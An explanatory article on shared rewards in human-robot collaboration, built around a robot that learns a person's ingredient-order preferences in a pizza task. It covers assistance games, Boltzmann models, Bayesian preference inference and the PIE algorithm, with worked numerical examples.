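# Shared reward in human-robot collaboration: combining a task goal with a learned human preference

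## What is a shared reward, and why split it into a goal and a preference?

In human-robot collaboration, a shared reward is one numerical objective that a person and a robot both try to maximise while they work on the same task. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simple case in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*. A robot arm passes ingredients from storage to a person, who assembles a pizza. Both know the recipe, which might call for sauce, cheese, pepperoni, mushrooms and olives, but only the person knows that they want the cheese on before the sauce. If the robot hands over the sauce first, the pizza will still end up with everything on it, but the person has to wait for the cheese, send the sauce back, or put up with an order they dislike.

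A reward for this situation has to score both progress on the task and how well the work matches what this particular person wants. The goal reward scores progress, so it is high when a topping that belongs on the pizza moves from storage towards the pizza. The preference reward scores the match with the person's wishes. Candon and colleagues add the two together, with a weight on the preference reward, and the robot learns only the preference. The underlying methods come from earlier work, which mostly used a shared reward without separate parts.

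### One reward, two players

A state describes the situation at one moment. Here, that means which ingredients are in storage, at the workstation and on the pizza. An action is something an agent can do in that state. For example, the robot can pick up the broccoli or place it at the workstation, and the person can add the pepperoni or return it. A reward is a number that depends on the state and on what the agents do. A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each state, or how likely each action is. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts as $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

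With two agents in the same world, this becomes a two-player Markov game. At each step, both agents see the state and act. "Markov" means that the next state, which may be partly random, depends only on the current state and the two actions. In general, the players may have different rewards and may even be opponents.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used such a game to model a robot that helps a person without knowing what the person wants. Both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the person's action, $a^R$ is the robot's, and $\theta$ stands for whatever numbers define the person's objective. The person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with only a probability for each value it might have. The aim is to find the pair of policies that maximises the expected discounted total:

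$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using that method directly. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. Making the robot's reward equal to the person's fixes this, because the robot is then rewarded when the person gets coffee. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as efficiently as they would alone, which can be a poor way to teach the robot.

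In one of their examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.54$, and the robot starts out treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.08. A robot that treats this as expert behaviour learns only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, and the total comes to 49.68. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets that as a nearly even preference, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The person's items are worth 0.08 less, but the robot's are worth 1.4 more. The objective doesn't need separate terms for teaching and learning, because both increase the reward that the two players share.

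Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that it amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. Even so, researchers could solve only small games, typically with about ten possible objectives or fewer.

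Researchers now usually call these models assistance games, and the games have become much larger. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which was one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next actions, and the assistant uses those predictions to search ahead. Human players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. With its help, players also needed significantly fewer block actions than when they built alone. The reward is +1 for each correct block that either player places or breaks and −1 for each incorrect one. It doesn't include preferences about how the house is built, such as leaving the roof until last. The pizza robot, by contrast, knows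 the goal and has to learn how the person wants the work done.

Theory from 2026 shows limits on what such systems can guarantee. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a repeated game between a person and an assistant in which the person's wishes may change between rounds. In the long run, their algorithms achieve at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe exact solutions as intractable in general, but they identify a class of games in which it is enough for the person and the assistant to do one round of reasoning about each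 other.

### Inferring a reward from what a person does

To learn $\theta$ from behaviour, the robot needs a model of how rewards lead to actions. People sometimes slip or get distracted, so a model in which they always take the best action would break at the first mistake. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, also known as noisy rationality, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

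$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta R(s,a'))}$$

The sum runs over all the actions open to the person. The rationality coefficient, $\beta$, sets how reliably they pick the action with the highest reward. When $\beta$ is 0 they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always pick that action. Candon and colleagues use the reward of the current step for $R$, whereas models of longer tasks often use the expected future reward.

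Suppose the cheese and the sauce are both within reach. Adding either one earns a goal reward of 1, and adding the cheese first earns this person another 1 for preference. The total reward is then 2 for cheese and 1 for sauce, and the chance of choosing cheese is $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. The goal reward cancels out because it is the same for both actions, so the person's choice here depends only on their preference and on $\beta$.

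Bayesian inference runs the model in the other direction. The robot holds a probability for each candidate objective, and after each action it multiplies that probability by how likely the objective made the action:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)\propto P(a\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Ramachandran and Amir combined noisy choice with explicit prior probabilities over rewards in 2007. In the pizza example, the robot considers two equally likely kinds of person, one who prefers cheese first and one who prefers sauce first equally strongly. The table gives the results of the two formulas.

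| $\beta$ | Chance that a cheese-first person adds cheese first | Robot's belief in "cheese first" after one such choice | After three such choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the last row, the robot assumes $\beta = 10$ and is almost certain of the person's preference after a single choice. This is a risk as well as a benefit, because one slip by the person is enough to make the robot almost certain of the wrong preference.

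The same update works for other kinds of behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how to treat demonstrations, comparisons, pushing the robot away and even switching it off as choices of this kind, each giving some evidence about the reward.

Some actions give the robot no information about what the person wants. In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the person's first block suits both candidate shapes equally well, so the robot's belief does not change. A later placement is the only good move for the intended shape but one of two good moves for the other. Even if the person is perfectly rational, this placement at most doubles the odds in favour of the intended shape, so a robot that initially gave that shape a probability below one-third will still favour the wrong one. Their remedy is for the robot to assume that the person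 chooses actions partly to inform it.

The Boltzmann formula has decent theoretical support. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that it is the only consistent rule under certain axioms, including that adding an option must not change the relative odds of the existing ones. That axiom fails when options are near-duplicates. If a robot listed ten ways of spreading the sauce and one way of adding cheese as eleven separate actions, it would expect a person who liked both equally to choose sauce ten times out of eleven. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by treating equivalent placements as a single action. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* also points out that choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the size of the rewards, so a careful person with mild preferences can look just like a careless person with strong ones.

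Real people, however, can behave very differently from a model that maximises reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two simulated Minecraft players purely to maximise reward, one of them an approximation of the Boltzmann model. After three minutes, the simulated players had built 79% and 82% of the house, while human subjects had built 25%. Both also predicted human actions far worse than models that had learned from recordings of people. This matters for learning preferences because, as *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues, a model that cannot explain behaviour under a known reward cannot recover the right reward from behaviour either. The mismatch may be milder in the pizza task, which has far fewer actions than the over 20,000 in Minecraft, but that is a guess.

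### Why keep the goal and the preference apart?

Candon and colleagues give two reasons for splitting the reward, and assume that both hold in their task. One is that failing to advance the task may be worse than violating a preference. For example, a pizza that needs cheese is wrong without it, but putting the cheese on top of the sauce against someone's preference still makes the right pizza, even if it annoys them.

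This point comes from Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), who object in *Learning Human Preferences over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* that a single score mixes up what the robot must do with what the person would merely like. A robot helping to cook has to pass the required ingredients, but how often it opens the kitchen cabinets is a matter of taste. When it tidies a room, it has to pick up all the small objects, but the person can choose the order. Their planner uses preferences only to choose among plans that complete the task. Adding two rewards gives the goal weaker priority, since a large enough preference reward could still outweigh it.

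The other reason for the split is that both partners often know the goal, while only the person knows the preference. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) gives the example of a person and a robot unloading a dishwasher. Both know that the dishes have to come out, but only the person knows that they do not trust the robot with the glasses. Designers can give the robot the goal directly, so it has to infer only the preference from behaviour. In the pizza task, this leaves eight preference weights to learn: six about the order of ingredients and two about how many may sit on the shared workspace at once. The robot can also be useful before it has learned any of these weights. In the simulations of Candon and colleagues, it chose actions using only the goal reward while it collected evidence about the preference.

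A known goal reward should also help the robot tell careful people from careless ones. If the robot knows how much each action advances the task, it can roughly estimate $\beta$ from the person's choices between more and less useful actions, then use that estimate to judge how strong the person's preferences are. This works only if the goal reward is on the right scale.

The simplest alternative is to reward only task success. This is better when the person does not care how the work gets done, or cares too little to justify teaching the robot, because the robot needs no feedback and cannot act on a misread preference. The Minecraft assistant shows how much help such a reward can produce, even with a hidden goal. For the pizza, though, a task-only reward gives the same score to both orders of cheese and sauce, so more training would not make the robot pass the cheese first. A designer could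 write "cheese before sauce" into the recipe, but would have to do so again for each new person.

The opposite approach is to learn the goal too, as part of a single reward. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning allows this, and any sum of a goal and a preference is already a single reward with unknown parameters. This approach works best when nobody can write the goal down in advance, as when a cook chooses toppings along the way. A robot with a fixed recipe would keep offering that cook the wrong ingredients.

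If a robot already knows the recipe, learning it again from behaviour wastes evidence and can mislead the robot. Suppose a person makes three pizzas, all with olives, and puts the cheese on first each time. A robot that learns everything from behaviour treats the olives and the order as the same kind of habit, so it may offer olives on a fourth pizza that should have none. A robot with a separate goal reward is given the new recipe and keeps what it has learned about the cheese. Experiments are needed to show how much this helps in practice. Zhao and colleagues compared a split reward with a single learned one in simulation, on a task of clearing objects from a shared workspace. Candon and colleagues varied the feedback and the assumed rationality in their pizza task but used the split reward throughout, so they did not make this comparison.

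## How are the two parts combined into one reward?

Candon and colleagues multiply the preference reward by a trade-off weight, $\lambda$, and add it to the goal reward:

$$R(s,a_R,a_H)=R^{\text{goal}}(s,a_R,a_H)+\lambda R^{\text{pref}}(s,a_R,a_H)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a_R$ is the robot's action and $a_H$ is the person's. The designer sets $\lambda$ to suit the task. At 0 the robot ignores preferences, and the larger the value, the more progress it will give up to satisfy one. (The original equations use $\gamma$ for this weight, which here means the discount factor.)

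Each part then splits into a term for the robot and a term for the person:

$$R^{\text{goal}}=R^{\text{goal}}_R(s,a_R)+R^{\text{goal}}_H(s,a_H)$$

$$R^{\text{pref}}=w\cdot\phi_R(s,a_R)+w\cdot\phi_H(s,a_H)=w\cdot\big(\phi_R(s,a_R)+\phi_H(s,a_H)\big)$$

The features, $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$, are lists of measurable properties that a person can have preferences about, such as whether the cheese comes before the sauce. The preference weights, $w$, are a list of the same length. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. A positive weight means the person likes the feature, a negative weight means they dislike it, and a weight of 0 means they don't care.

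Collecting the terms by agent gives each of them a reward of their own:

$$R_R=R^{\text{goal}}_R+\lambda\, w\cdot\phi_R \qquad\qquad R_H=R^{\text{goal}}_H+\lambda\, w\cdot\phi_H$$

The shared reward is the sum of the two parts. Since $a_H$ doesn't appear in $R_R$, and $a_R$ doesn't appear in $R_H$, each agent can pick its own best action for the current step without guessing what the other will do. But over several steps the agents do affect each other, because the person can't add cheese that the robot hasn't passed.

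For example, in a small version of the pizza task, the pizza needs cheese and sauce but no olives, and all three are still in storage. The goal reward is 1 for passing a needed ingredient, −1 for passing the olives, and 0 for waiting. The only feature is 1 if the robot passes the cheese first and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are as follows.

| Robot's action | Goal reward | Feature | Total for a cheese-first person ($w=1$) | Total for a sauce-first person ($w=-1$) |
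|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass the sauce | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass the olives | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cheese and sauce both have a goal reward of 1, so the preference breaks the tie. A robot that always takes the best action therefore passes the cheese first to one person and the sauce first to the other, and it never passes the olives to either.

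Candon and colleagues' simulated robot acted on the goal reward alone, choosing actions by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$. Here it would pass the cheese 40% of the time, pass the sauce 40%, wait 15% and pass the olives 5%. If it also counted the preference of a person who wants the cheese first, it would pass the cheese 52% of the time and the sauce 32%.

Doubling $w$ and halving $\lambda$ would leave every total in the table unchanged. A value of $\lambda$ therefore means little until the designer has fixed the scale of the weights.

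### Why the person and the robot share one set of weights

The person and the robot have different actions in the pizza task, so their features have to describe different events, but the same $w$ multiplies both. In the small example, $\phi_R$ is 1 when the robot passes the cheese first, and the matching $\phi_H$ would be 1 when the person adds the cheese first.

Suppose now that both ingredients are within the person's reach and equally useful, and that the robot initially considers the person equally likely to prefer cheese first or sauce first. With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, seeing the person add the cheese first raises its belief in "cheese first" to about 62%. The robot's own reward uses the same preference weight, so it now has a reason to pass the cheese first on the next pizza. It has learned this without anyone commenting on its behaviour and without ever putting an ingredient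 on a pizza itself.

If the two agents had separate weights, the robot could learn from the same observation only how the person likes to do their own part. To learn about its own part, the robot would need explicit feedback, such as presses of an approval button. Candon and colleagues point to earlier findings that people may give a robot less feedback as a collaboration goes on, whereas they keep acting as long as there is work to do. Most earlier work on interactive robot learning defined preferences over the robot's behaviour alone, so it had no reason to use the person's own actions on the task.

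Because the weights are shared, any misreading of the person's actions directly affects the robot's behaviour. The two sets of features must also match in both scale and meaning. If $\phi_R$ were 2 for an event where $\phi_H$ is 1, the robot could learn the right weight from the person and still act on it twice as strongly as it should.

### What the formula assumes

The first assumption is that the roles are fixed, so each agent has its own list of actions and its own goal term, and the robot never has to work out who should do the next step. This assumption fails when the partners divide up the work as they go. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that talks with a person to decide which of them should do each step. The robot compares Q-values, which estimate the future reward if it or the person did the step. Its designers argue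 that this comparison is not enough, because a person's time is worth more than a robot's, and people may refuse requests and make their own. They therefore give human effort extra weight and treat a request such as "I'll do this one" as a constraint on the plan. The formula of Candon and colleagues has no way to represent this division of work.

They also assume that the robot knows the goal and the features, so it only has to learn the weights. Narcomey and colleagues similarly fix three kinds of preference in advance in their table-setting task: whether cupboards and drawers end up open or closed, how many of them the robot operates, and the order of the sub-tasks. The assumption fails when a person cares about something that isn't on the list. Suppose someone reaches for whichever container is nearest, and the cheese is usually nearest. None of the pizza features describes distance, so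 the robot will attribute the choice to a feature it does have and conclude that the person wants cheese first. Candon and colleagues suggest that future robots could learn the features as well.

The third assumption is that the preference does not conflict with the goal. In the table above, the preference only decides between two equally useful actions, so the robot loses no progress by following it, and any positive $\lambda$ leads to the same choice. The pizza task does not fit this assumption as neatly, because some people want only one ingredient on the shared workspace at a time. If the cheese is already there, the goal reward favours passing the sauce, but the preference favours waiting. The robot's next action can't satisfy both, although the finished pizza can. Candon and colleagues include this preference and still assume that there is no conflict, so they presumably mean conflict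 over the finished task rather than at each step.

The goal and the preference can conflict more sharply in robot navigation. *HALO* (2025) uses the same kind of weighted sum, with hand-written terms for the robot's heading and its distance from the destination, plus a reward learned from human preferences with a weight of 1/5. The learned reward replaces a hand-written penalty for obstacles. A straight path through a crowd would do well on the goal terms and badly on the preference term, so the robot must weigh one against the other. *HALO* treats avoiding obstacles as a preference, though many people would call it a requirement, so designers have some freedom in what they count as a preference. Narcomey and colleagues use a definition from planning research that allows for conflict, in which a preference is a condition that the user would like to see met but will accept going unmet if meeting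 it takes too much effort or clashes with other goals.

Fourth, the person's preferences for the two team members have to be aligned. This condition justifies using the same $w$ for both, and it is probably the easiest of the five to get wrong. It fails for the person unloading the dishwasher, who wants to handle the glasses but doesn't trust the robot with them. Driving research offers experimental evidence. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulated 9.6-mile route. In a later session, the same students rode in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery so that the students would not recognise their own driving. The students tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also tended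 to believe that the style they preferred was their own, although the style they took for theirs correlated little with how they had driven.

A robot that copied these students' weights would have driven too aggressively for them, and asking them whether it drove as they did would not have exposed the mistake. The sample was small and young, and riding in a car differs from working with a robot. Still, Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* similarly found that most people prefer a car that drives like a less aggressive version of themselves. More aggressive drivers also expected a somewhat more aggressive car, which suggests that a person's own behaviour is still informative if the robot corrects for the gap between how they drive and how they want to be driven. Participants who trusted the technology expected a car that behaved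 much as they did, so the correction would have to differ between people.

The assumption looks safer for the order of pizza ingredients than for speed, force or the handling of fragile things. Both partners help determine the order, so someone who likes to add the cheese before the sauce has an obvious reason to want it passed first. Speed, force and handling depend on who is acting, and people may well want a machine to be gentler or slower than they are.

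The last assumption is that the preference reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features. Candon and colleagues chose this form to keep the reward interpretable, so that a designer can see from each weight what the robot has inferred about the person. A weighted sum also provides a way to trade off conflicting preferences. Narcomey and colleagues describe a kitchen in which every cupboard starts out open and the user wants the robot both to keep the cupboards closed and to operate as few of them as possible, so the robot can't fully satisfy both preferences. Narcomey and colleagues treat all preferences as equally important, whereas a linear reward with learned weights can represent which of the two matters more to this user.

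A linear reward cannot express a preference for a middle value, such as moderate speed, because a positive weight on speed makes faster always better and a negative weight makes slower always better. Designers can often get around this by changing the feature. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot physically assists a person, defines preferred ranges for speed and contact force, each with a weight for how much the person cares about it. The reward is then no longer linear in speed, but it can still be linear in a feature such as "speed is within the preferred range". Assistax gives both agents the range, but a robot with a new user would have to learn it.

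Preferences can also depend on each other. A person might want the cheese first only on pizzas with mushrooms. Separate weights for cheese first and for mushrooms can't express this, but a feature for the combination can. The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Candon and colleagues mention neural networks as an alternative for more complex preferences. A network could learn such combinations by itself, but its weights would be much harder to interpret.

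### When the two actions matter together

Some preferences are about what both partners do at the same moment. For example, the person may not want their hand and the robot's gripper to enter the workspace at the same time. Either may reach in alone, so the preference reward should be −1 when both reach in and 0 otherwise.

Let $f$ be the robot's term and $g$ the person's. Their sums would have to be:

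$$f(\text{stay})+g(\text{stay})=0$$

$$f(\text{reach})+g(\text{stay})=0$$

$$f(\text{stay})+g(\text{reach})=0$$

$$f(\text{reach})+g(\text{reach})=-1$$

Adding the second and third equations and subtracting the first gives $f(\text{reach})+g(\text{reach})=0$, which contradicts the fourth. So no choice of $f$ and $g$ works, whether they are linear functions or neural networks, as long as each depends on only one agent's action. Letting them also depend on the state doesn't help, because both agents choose in the same state and the argument applies to each state separately.

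A robot that has only separate terms can at best learn an approximation. The sums with the smallest total squared error are 0.25 when both agents stay out, −0.25 when one reaches in and −0.75 when both do. Either agent then lowers the sum by 0.5 by reaching in, whatever the other does. The robot becomes reluctant to pass ingredients even when the person is well back, and it still has no extra reason to wait when the person is about to move.

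The same problem affects the goal reward. In the clearing task of Zhao and colleagues, an agent can't move a heavy object alone, so both must choose it at the same time. Apart from a fixed penalty per step, the reward is 2 if both agents try and 0 otherwise. Adding a separate term for each agent's action can't produce these values. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by using a task reward that depends on both actions. Fixed roles would not remove the problem, since two partners with permanent roles at either end of a heavy table still have to lift together.

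The general cure is a joint term, which depends on both actions. For the pizza, the designer could add a feature $\phi_J(s,a_R,a_H)$ that is 1 only when both reach in:

$$R^{\text{pref}}=w\cdot(\phi_R+\phi_H)+w_J\,\phi_J(s,a_R,a_H)$$

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much such terms help in larger teams. In one game, six agents each choose between two actions, and the team earns more the more evenly it splits, so neither action is good in itself. Neural networks with a term for every possible pair of agents, or for every possible trio, ranked the team's options almost perfectly. Terms for only separate pairs, chosen at random, were not enough. In another game, the team earns a reward only if exactly one of the six agents acts, and even networks with terms for every pair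 or trio failed. This problem doesn't arise with one person and one robot, because a term for the pair can represent any reward that depends on their two actions.

*Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) uses one shared reward for a team of several people and robots. One part of the reward gives credit for completed tasks, with less for late ones, and another subtracts penalties for poor coordination, including incompatible choices and conflicts over control. These penalties reflect the team's objective rather than any one person's preferences, but a learned preference could take the same form.

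A joint term makes the robot's decision harder, because its best action depends on what the person is about to do. Suppose that passing the cheese adds 1 to the reward, waiting adds 0, and reaching in together subtracts 4. If the person will reach in with probability $p$, passing the cheese has an expected reward of $1-4p$, so the robot should pass it only when $p$ is below 25%. The person's actions also become harder to interpret. Someone who leaves the cheese alone may be waiting for the gripper to move away. To learn from that pause, the robot needs a model of what the person expects it to do. Zhao and colleagues, for example, assume that the person expects the robot to make the best matching move.

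A simpler remedy is enough when one partner clearly moves first. If the state records that the person's hand is already in the workspace, the robot's own reward term can penalise reaching in. The only cases left are those in which both start at once, which can still happen in Candon and colleagues' model because the agents choose their actions simultaneously.

### Other ways to divide the reward

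The two-part form is one of several. Zhao and colleagues add a third part, a reward for the robot's own constraints. For example, a two-finger gripper may struggle with a smooth glass, so this part gives a low reward for picking one up. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (2024), Qin, Ban and colleagues study simulated robots that feed and bathe people. The person's reward has a task part and a preference part from the start, while the robot starts with only the task part and later adds an estimate of the preference.

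| Form | Person's reward | Robot's reward | What the robot has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, shared (Candon and colleagues) | Goal + λ × preference, for the person's actions | Goal + λ × preference, for the robot's actions | One set of weights that applies to both agents |
| Three parts, shared (Zhao and colleagues) | Task + robot's part + person's part | The same total | The person's part, which covers only the person's own actions |
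| Different at first (Qin and colleagues) | Task + preference | Task alone, then task + estimated preference | The weights in the person's preference reward |

The extra robot part adds less than it may seem to, because both partners know it in advance and a designer using the two-part form could include the same cost in the robot's goal term. A more important difference is what the person can have preferences about. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the person's part of their reward can't express a wish about how the robot should contribute, because it depends only on the person's action. Candon and colleagues' form can express such a wish, but unlike Zhao and colleagues' task reward, it can't reward a joint lift.

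The approaches also differ in how much authority they give each partner. The three-part sum includes the robot's constraints as well as the person's preferences, so the best plan for the team may require the person to do something they would rather not do. Candon and colleagues instead require the robot to follow the person's preferences and give it none of its own.

At the start of a collaboration, a robot using the form from Qin and colleagues can behave the same way as one using the two-part form, since a robot that knows nothing about the person's preferences may act on the goal alone in either case. The two forms differ in what the robot can gain from learning more. If the preference is already part of its objective, waiting briefly to see whether the person reaches for the cheese or the sauce can help it earn more reward later, whereas waiting would only delay a robot whose objective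 is the task alone. Candon and colleagues did not use this advantage in their simulations, where the robot neither asked about preferences nor planned its actions to reveal them.

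## How does the robot learn the preference while the work goes on?

Candon and colleagues estimate the preference weights, $w$, with an algorithm called PIE, short for preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a signal the person sends the robot deliberately, here by pressing one of two buttons to approve or disapprove of what it has just done. Implicit feedback is what the person's own actions reveal about their preferences, as when they add the cheese while the sauce is also within reach.

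### From what the robot sees to an estimate

At each step, both agents act, and the robot records what it saw as a set of accepted actions, $f^+$, and a set of rejected ones, $f^-$.

| What the robot sees | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The person adds the cheese | Adding the cheese | Everything else the person could have done |
| The robot passes the cheese and the person approves | Passing the cheese | Everything else the robot could have done |
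| The robot passes the cheese and the person disapproves | Everything else the robot could have done | Passing the cheese |
| The person presses nothing | No entry for the buttons | No entry for the buttons |

The sets come from INQUIRE, an earlier framework for robots that learn from a dedicated teacher. INQUIRE handles a demonstration with the same mathematics that PIE uses for the person's own action, but in INQUIRE the accepted and rejected actions are the robot's. A robot using INQUIRE also asks the teacher questions, whereas one using PIE works with whatever the person offers.

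The sets include only actions that are possible in the current state. If the cheese is the only ingredient within reach, adding it shows that the person would rather use it than send it back, but not whether they prefer it to the sauce. The ingredients the robot passes therefore limit what it can learn from the person's actions.

The robot then looks for the weights that make all the accepted sets as likely as possible. It scores each action with the Boltzmann model:

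$$B_m(s,a)=\exp\Big(\beta_m\big[R^{\text{goal}}_{\text{agent}}(s,a)+\lambda\,w\cdot\phi_{\text{agent}}(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\prod_{(f^+_m,\,f^-_m,\,s)}\frac{\sum_{a\in f^+_m}B_m(s,a)}{\sum_{a\in f^+_m\cup f^-_m}B_m(s,a)}$$

The letter $m$ stands for the type of feedback. The agent is the person for implicit feedback and the robot for a button press. Each fraction is the probability that a noisy choice among all possible actions would fall in the accepted set. The rationality coefficient $\beta_{\text{imp}}$ is how reliable the robot assumes the person to be when acting on their reward, and the coefficient $\beta_{\text{exp}}$ is how reliable it assumes they are when judging the robot's actions.

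The robot usually learns more from an approval than from a disapproval. Suppose it can pass any of five equally useful ingredients, and the only feature is whether it passes the cheese first. The feature's weight $w$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, with $\beta_{\text{exp}}=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$. If the robot passes the cheese and the person approves, the probability it assigns to $w=+1$ rises from 0.50 to 0.83. If the person disapproves, it falls only to 0.39, because a disapproval rules out just one of the five actions.

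PIE doesn't limit the weights to two values. It keeps a sample of weight vectors, which start at random, and moves each of them uphill on the logarithm of the likelihood, a method called gradient ascent. The direction of each move is

$$\nabla\log\mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_{(f^+_m,\,f^-_m,\,s)}\beta_m\lambda\,\big(\bar\phi_{f^+_m}-\bar\phi_{f^+_m\cup f^-_m}\big)$$

where each $\bar\phi$ is an average of the features, weighted by $B_m$. The first average covers the accepted actions and the second covers all of them. For the person's own action, this is the difference between what they did and what the current weights predicted. If $w=0$, and cheese and sauce are the only options and equally useful, the model predicts a cheese feature of 0.5. The person adds the cheese, so the feature is actually 1. With $\beta_{\text{imp}}=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the gradient is 0.5. At $w=1$, the model already predicts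 0.73, so the same action gives a gradient of only 0.27.

At each step, the robot refits the weights to every observation so far. It starts from the previous estimates, which keeps refitting fast as observations accumulate. It uses the average of the samples as its working estimate.

The set of samples that Candon and colleagues call a belief isn't Bayesian, unlike the beliefs in the earlier examples. The robot adjusts each sample towards the best fit, and the likelihood doesn't account for how plausible the weights were beforehand. If the record contains only the person's actions and approvals, the likelihood has no separate local peaks, so samples that have been adjusted far enough all fit about equally well. Disapprovals can create several peaks, and then it helps to have samples in different places. The spread of the samples is therefore a poor guide to how much the robot still has to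 learn. If a person always puts the cheese first, larger weights always fit their choices better, so the implementation has to limit the size of the weights or stop adjusting them at some point.

### Why the goal reward must be in the likelihood

People choose actions based on both the task goal and their own preferences. If the robot knows how useful an action was for the task, it can work out how much of the choice to attribute to preference.

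Suppose the person can add either cheese or sauce, and the feature is 1 for cheese and 0 for sauce. As before, $w$ is +1 or −1 with even odds, $\beta=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$. If the two ingredients are equally useful, a person adds cheese with probability 0.73 if $w=+1$ and 0.27 if $w=-1$. Seeing the person add cheese therefore raises the robot's belief in $w=+1$ from 0.5 to 0.73.

Now suppose the cheese still has a goal reward of 1, but the sauce has a goal reward of 0, perhaps because this pizza doesn't need any. The probabilities of adding the cheese become 0.95 and 0.73. Both kinds of person will probably add the cheese, so seeing someone add it raises the robot's belief only to $0.95/(0.95+0.73)$, or 0.57.

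| The person adds | Belief in $w=+1$ if both are equally useful | Belief in $w=+1$ if sauce has goal value 0 | The same, for a robot that ignores the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Sauce | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The second row shows that the goal can also make an action more informative. Someone who adds sauce although it doesn't help the task has given up some progress, so a preference for sauce becomes more likely than it would be if both options had helped the task equally.

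More data does not correct the error of a robot that ignores the goal. When the sauce has a goal value of 0, a person with $w=-1$ adds the cheese 73% of the time, because the goal outweighs the preference. A robot that ignores the goal expects the same rate from a person with $w=+1$, so after watching enough of these choices, it will become almost certain that this person has $w=+1$.

The same reasoning applies to the buttons. In the earlier example, the robot can pass cheese, sauce or unwanted olives, or wait. If it passes the olives and the person presses the disapproval button, its belief in "cheese first" rises only from 0.500 to 0.502, because the person would have objected to the olives whichever order they preferred.

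PIE uses only the reward of the current step. Candon and colleagues consider this reasonable because each action in the task takes a while and most useful actions earn a reward immediately. But someone who returns the mushrooms to make room for the cheese is planning a step ahead, and PIE would have to attribute the return to some immediate benefit.

### What the simulations found

Candon and colleagues simulated 100 collaborations of ten pizzas each, with a true preference chosen at random each time. The simulated person chose actions by the Boltzmann rule and pressed a button at every step to approve or disapprove of the robot's action. They approved only actions with the highest possible reward under their true weights, and disapproved of all others, even those that were nearly as good.

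The main measure was the distance between the robot's average estimate of the eight weights and their true values. After ten pizzas, this distance was 0.15 when the robot used both kinds of feedback, 0.25 with the buttons alone and 0.24 with the person's actions alone. The advantage of using both was statistically significant. However, the robot that used both got two observations per step instead of one, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from having different kinds of feedback and how much from having more feedback.

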